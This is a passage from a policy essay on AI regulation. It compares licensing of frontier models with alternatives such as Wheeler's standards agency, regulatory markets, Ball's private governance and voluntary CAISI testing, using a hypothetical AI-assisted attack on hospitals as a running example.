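Under this approach, the developer in the hospital case would have had no special duty in March. The criminal would have broken existing laws against hacking. The government would have spent the preceding years helping hospitals update their software, keep backups and practise working without computers. Those measures would also protect hospitals from worms written without AI, or with a foreign model that no American agency had licensed.

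Supporters of licensing can accept all of that and still object that many hospitals will not be ready in time. The essay's argument about slow adoption is less reassuring here, because criminals can adopt new tools without budget approval. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that testing before release can help defenders, so the dispute is mainly over whether the tester should be able to block a release.

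Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, objects to licensing from experience. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls overseeing more than three million licences to use the airwaves. The government had meant broadcast licences to promote diversity, competition and fairness, but the industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. The licences came to protect the companies that held them. (Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though Wheeler's article is hardly flattering to them.)

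He also expects "pirate AI". While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down an illegal radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter. Open-weight models make the same kind of evasion possible with AI.

The comparison with radio is weaker on competition than on piracy. A broadcaster's licence is valuable partly because nobody else may use the same frequency, whereas an agency could license any number of AI developers. Wheeler himself points out that AI models, unlike the airwaves, are not scarce.

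Wheeler still wants two of the three things Altman asked for: standards and a new federal agency to enforce them. Government, industry and civil society would together decide which effects of AI are unacceptable, and the standards would apply to every AI provider, not only the largest developers. In the hospital case, a standard might have required every provider to take steps against its model's use in attacks on critical services. If the developer hadn't taken those steps, the agency could have punished it in June.

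His favourite example of such a standard is closer to a licence than he suggests. A talking Elmo toy emits a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC criteria and carry the FCC's certification seal. If a frontier model needed a similar seal before anyone could sell it, and somebody could withhold the seal, the developer would in effect need a deployment licence.

### Licensing the regulators instead

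Hadfield has also developed an idea called regulatory markets, partly with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps somebody attack a hospital.
2. It licenses private companies or non-profits to act as regulators, and each works out its own rules and tests for achieving those outcomes.
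3. Every covered developer must choose one of these regulators and pay for its oversight.
4. The government checks the regulators' results, and can take away the licence of one that does badly.

According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that private bodies are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would push them to keep their rules up to date. A government office could also be smaller if it oversaw five regulators instead of testing every model.

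Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that opted in and met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with its model. *Liability for misuse of models*, an online discussion of the plan, quotes Ball as saying the government would have an absolute right to certify and decertify the private bodies, and to investigate them and the developers they oversee, but no broad power to write rules. If the government revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer overseen by that body would lose its protection.

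The two versions would have treated the developer of the hospital worm differently. In a regulatory market, the developer would have had to satisfy its private regulator, which might have insisted on tests for hacking before March. Under Ball's plan, it could have stayed outside the system and risked being sued. If it had joined, the hospitals probably could not have sued it for the criminal's misuse. The government might have found the private body negligent, but that would not have compensated the hospitals for their computers.

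Regulatory markets still involve licensing, because the government licenses the private regulators. If a regulator's rules forbid a developer to release a model without its approval, the developer needs a licence too, issued by that regulator. Ball's plan requires licences only for the regulators, because a developer can release its model without anyone's certificate.

Officials in either system would still have to judge whether the private tests were any good. If they can't tell whether one model is safe enough, they may not be able to tell whether a regulator has correctly decided that ten models are. Ball presumably intends the shared penalty to make developers choose their regulator carefully, but it might also make officials hesitate to revoke a regulator's licence if three leading developers depended on it.

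AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them, giving those bodies a reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing the risk would lose money if they were wrong. An article in The Dispatch compares private governance with the credit rating agencies that gave good ratings to bad investments before the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that most enforcement comes after deployment, so nobody stops a reckless company in time. The point about enforcement is true of Ball's plan but not necessarily of a compulsory regulatory market.

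Some supporters of private governance also see limits to it. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, say that some tasks can be done only by governments. Their essay appeared in the newsletter of Fathom, the non-profit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, shares Ball's preference for markets but questions how well the plan would work for the most transformative systems, or once governments treat AI mainly as a security matter. The June directive to Anthropic supports the second doubt, since protection from private lawsuits would not have stopped the Commerce Department.

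Lawmakers have begun to borrow from these proposals, mostly in milder forms. A 2026 Connecticut law lets a state department approve up to five private verifiers in a pilot scheme. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but wouldn't protect it completely. The FRONTIER Act's private auditors would need a licence too.

### Testing by invitation

In May 2026, a month before the government restricted Anthropic's models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a scheme that would need no new law. Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas.

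A developer would let CAISI test a model with significant new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If CAISI found that the model would expose critical systems to attack, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, which is the legal condition for using certain emergency powers. If so, CISA could use an existing fund to help public and private organisations look for weaknesses, analyse malicious software and protect their networks.

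In the hospital case, CAISI would have had the model from about mid-February. If its testers had found that it could write worms, CISA could have offered the hospitals help before the March launch. The developer could still have released the model on schedule.

Ball and Frazier think developers would agree to this, because none wants to explain why it skipped a government test shortly before a wave of attacks. They also present the scheme as the best way for developers to avoid compulsory review. But a careless developer could decline, and two or three weeks is a short time to protect thousands of hospitals. CISA's director might also find it hard to call an attack "specific" and imminent knowing only that a model could assist one.

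The government's June directive to Anthropic came less than six weeks after the article appeared. It weakened the argument that companies can avoid compulsion by cooperating, since Anthropic says it had cooperated. Ball and Frazier had considered three laws that a president might use to make vetting compulsory and found none convincing, but the three did not include export control law, which the government used in June. Still, nobody had tried their scheme as they designed it.

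Ball generally thinks most governance proposals are premature. According to a summary of his interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%, but fears that heavy regulation now could lock in poor rules. He prefers layers of technical defence and private governance.

Three days after the article, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed the White House's plans in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, including whether licensing is coming anyway. In June, Ball wrote on Hyperdimensional that the new executive order had in practice created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that something like it would probably last for at least the next few months. He was judging one administration, not predicting that Congress will have to license models. In the same post, he compared AI developers with the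 cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. He also argued that developers can learn which safeguards work only by releasing models to large numbers of real users, and that any long review would delay this.

### Which alternatives leave room for a licence?

Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that regulators could learn from lighter instruments before attempting approval fits some of these proposals much better than others.

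| Alternative | Who could have blocked the release in March? | Could licensing follow it or exist alongside it? |
|---|---|---|
| National registry | Nobody, once the developer had registered | Yes. An agency would already know who had to apply |
| Adverse-event reporting | Nobody | Yes. Reports could show which tests a licence should require |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | An insurer, by refusing cover | Yes, though Weil would use regulation mainly to fill gaps |
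| Rules on use and better defences | Nobody | The defences could, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing |
| Wheeler's standards and agency | Nobody, unless the standards required a certificate | Wheeler rejects it, but Congress could add it to the same agency |
| Regulatory markets | A private regulator, if its rules required approval | They already include it, at one level or two |
| Ball's private governance | Nobody | With difficulty, because joining would no longer be a free choice |
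| Voluntary testing | Nobody | Yes, as a trial, though Ball and Frazier hope to make it unnecessary |

The alternatives can also conflict. Weil's proposal depends on the hospitals being able to sue over a criminal's misuse of the model, while Ball would take away that right in exchange for private oversight. A government that adopted Ball's proposal and later decided that private oversight had failed would have neither lawsuits nor licences to rely on until it changed the law. Registration and incident reporting carry less of that risk, as long as developers don't face ruin for what they report.
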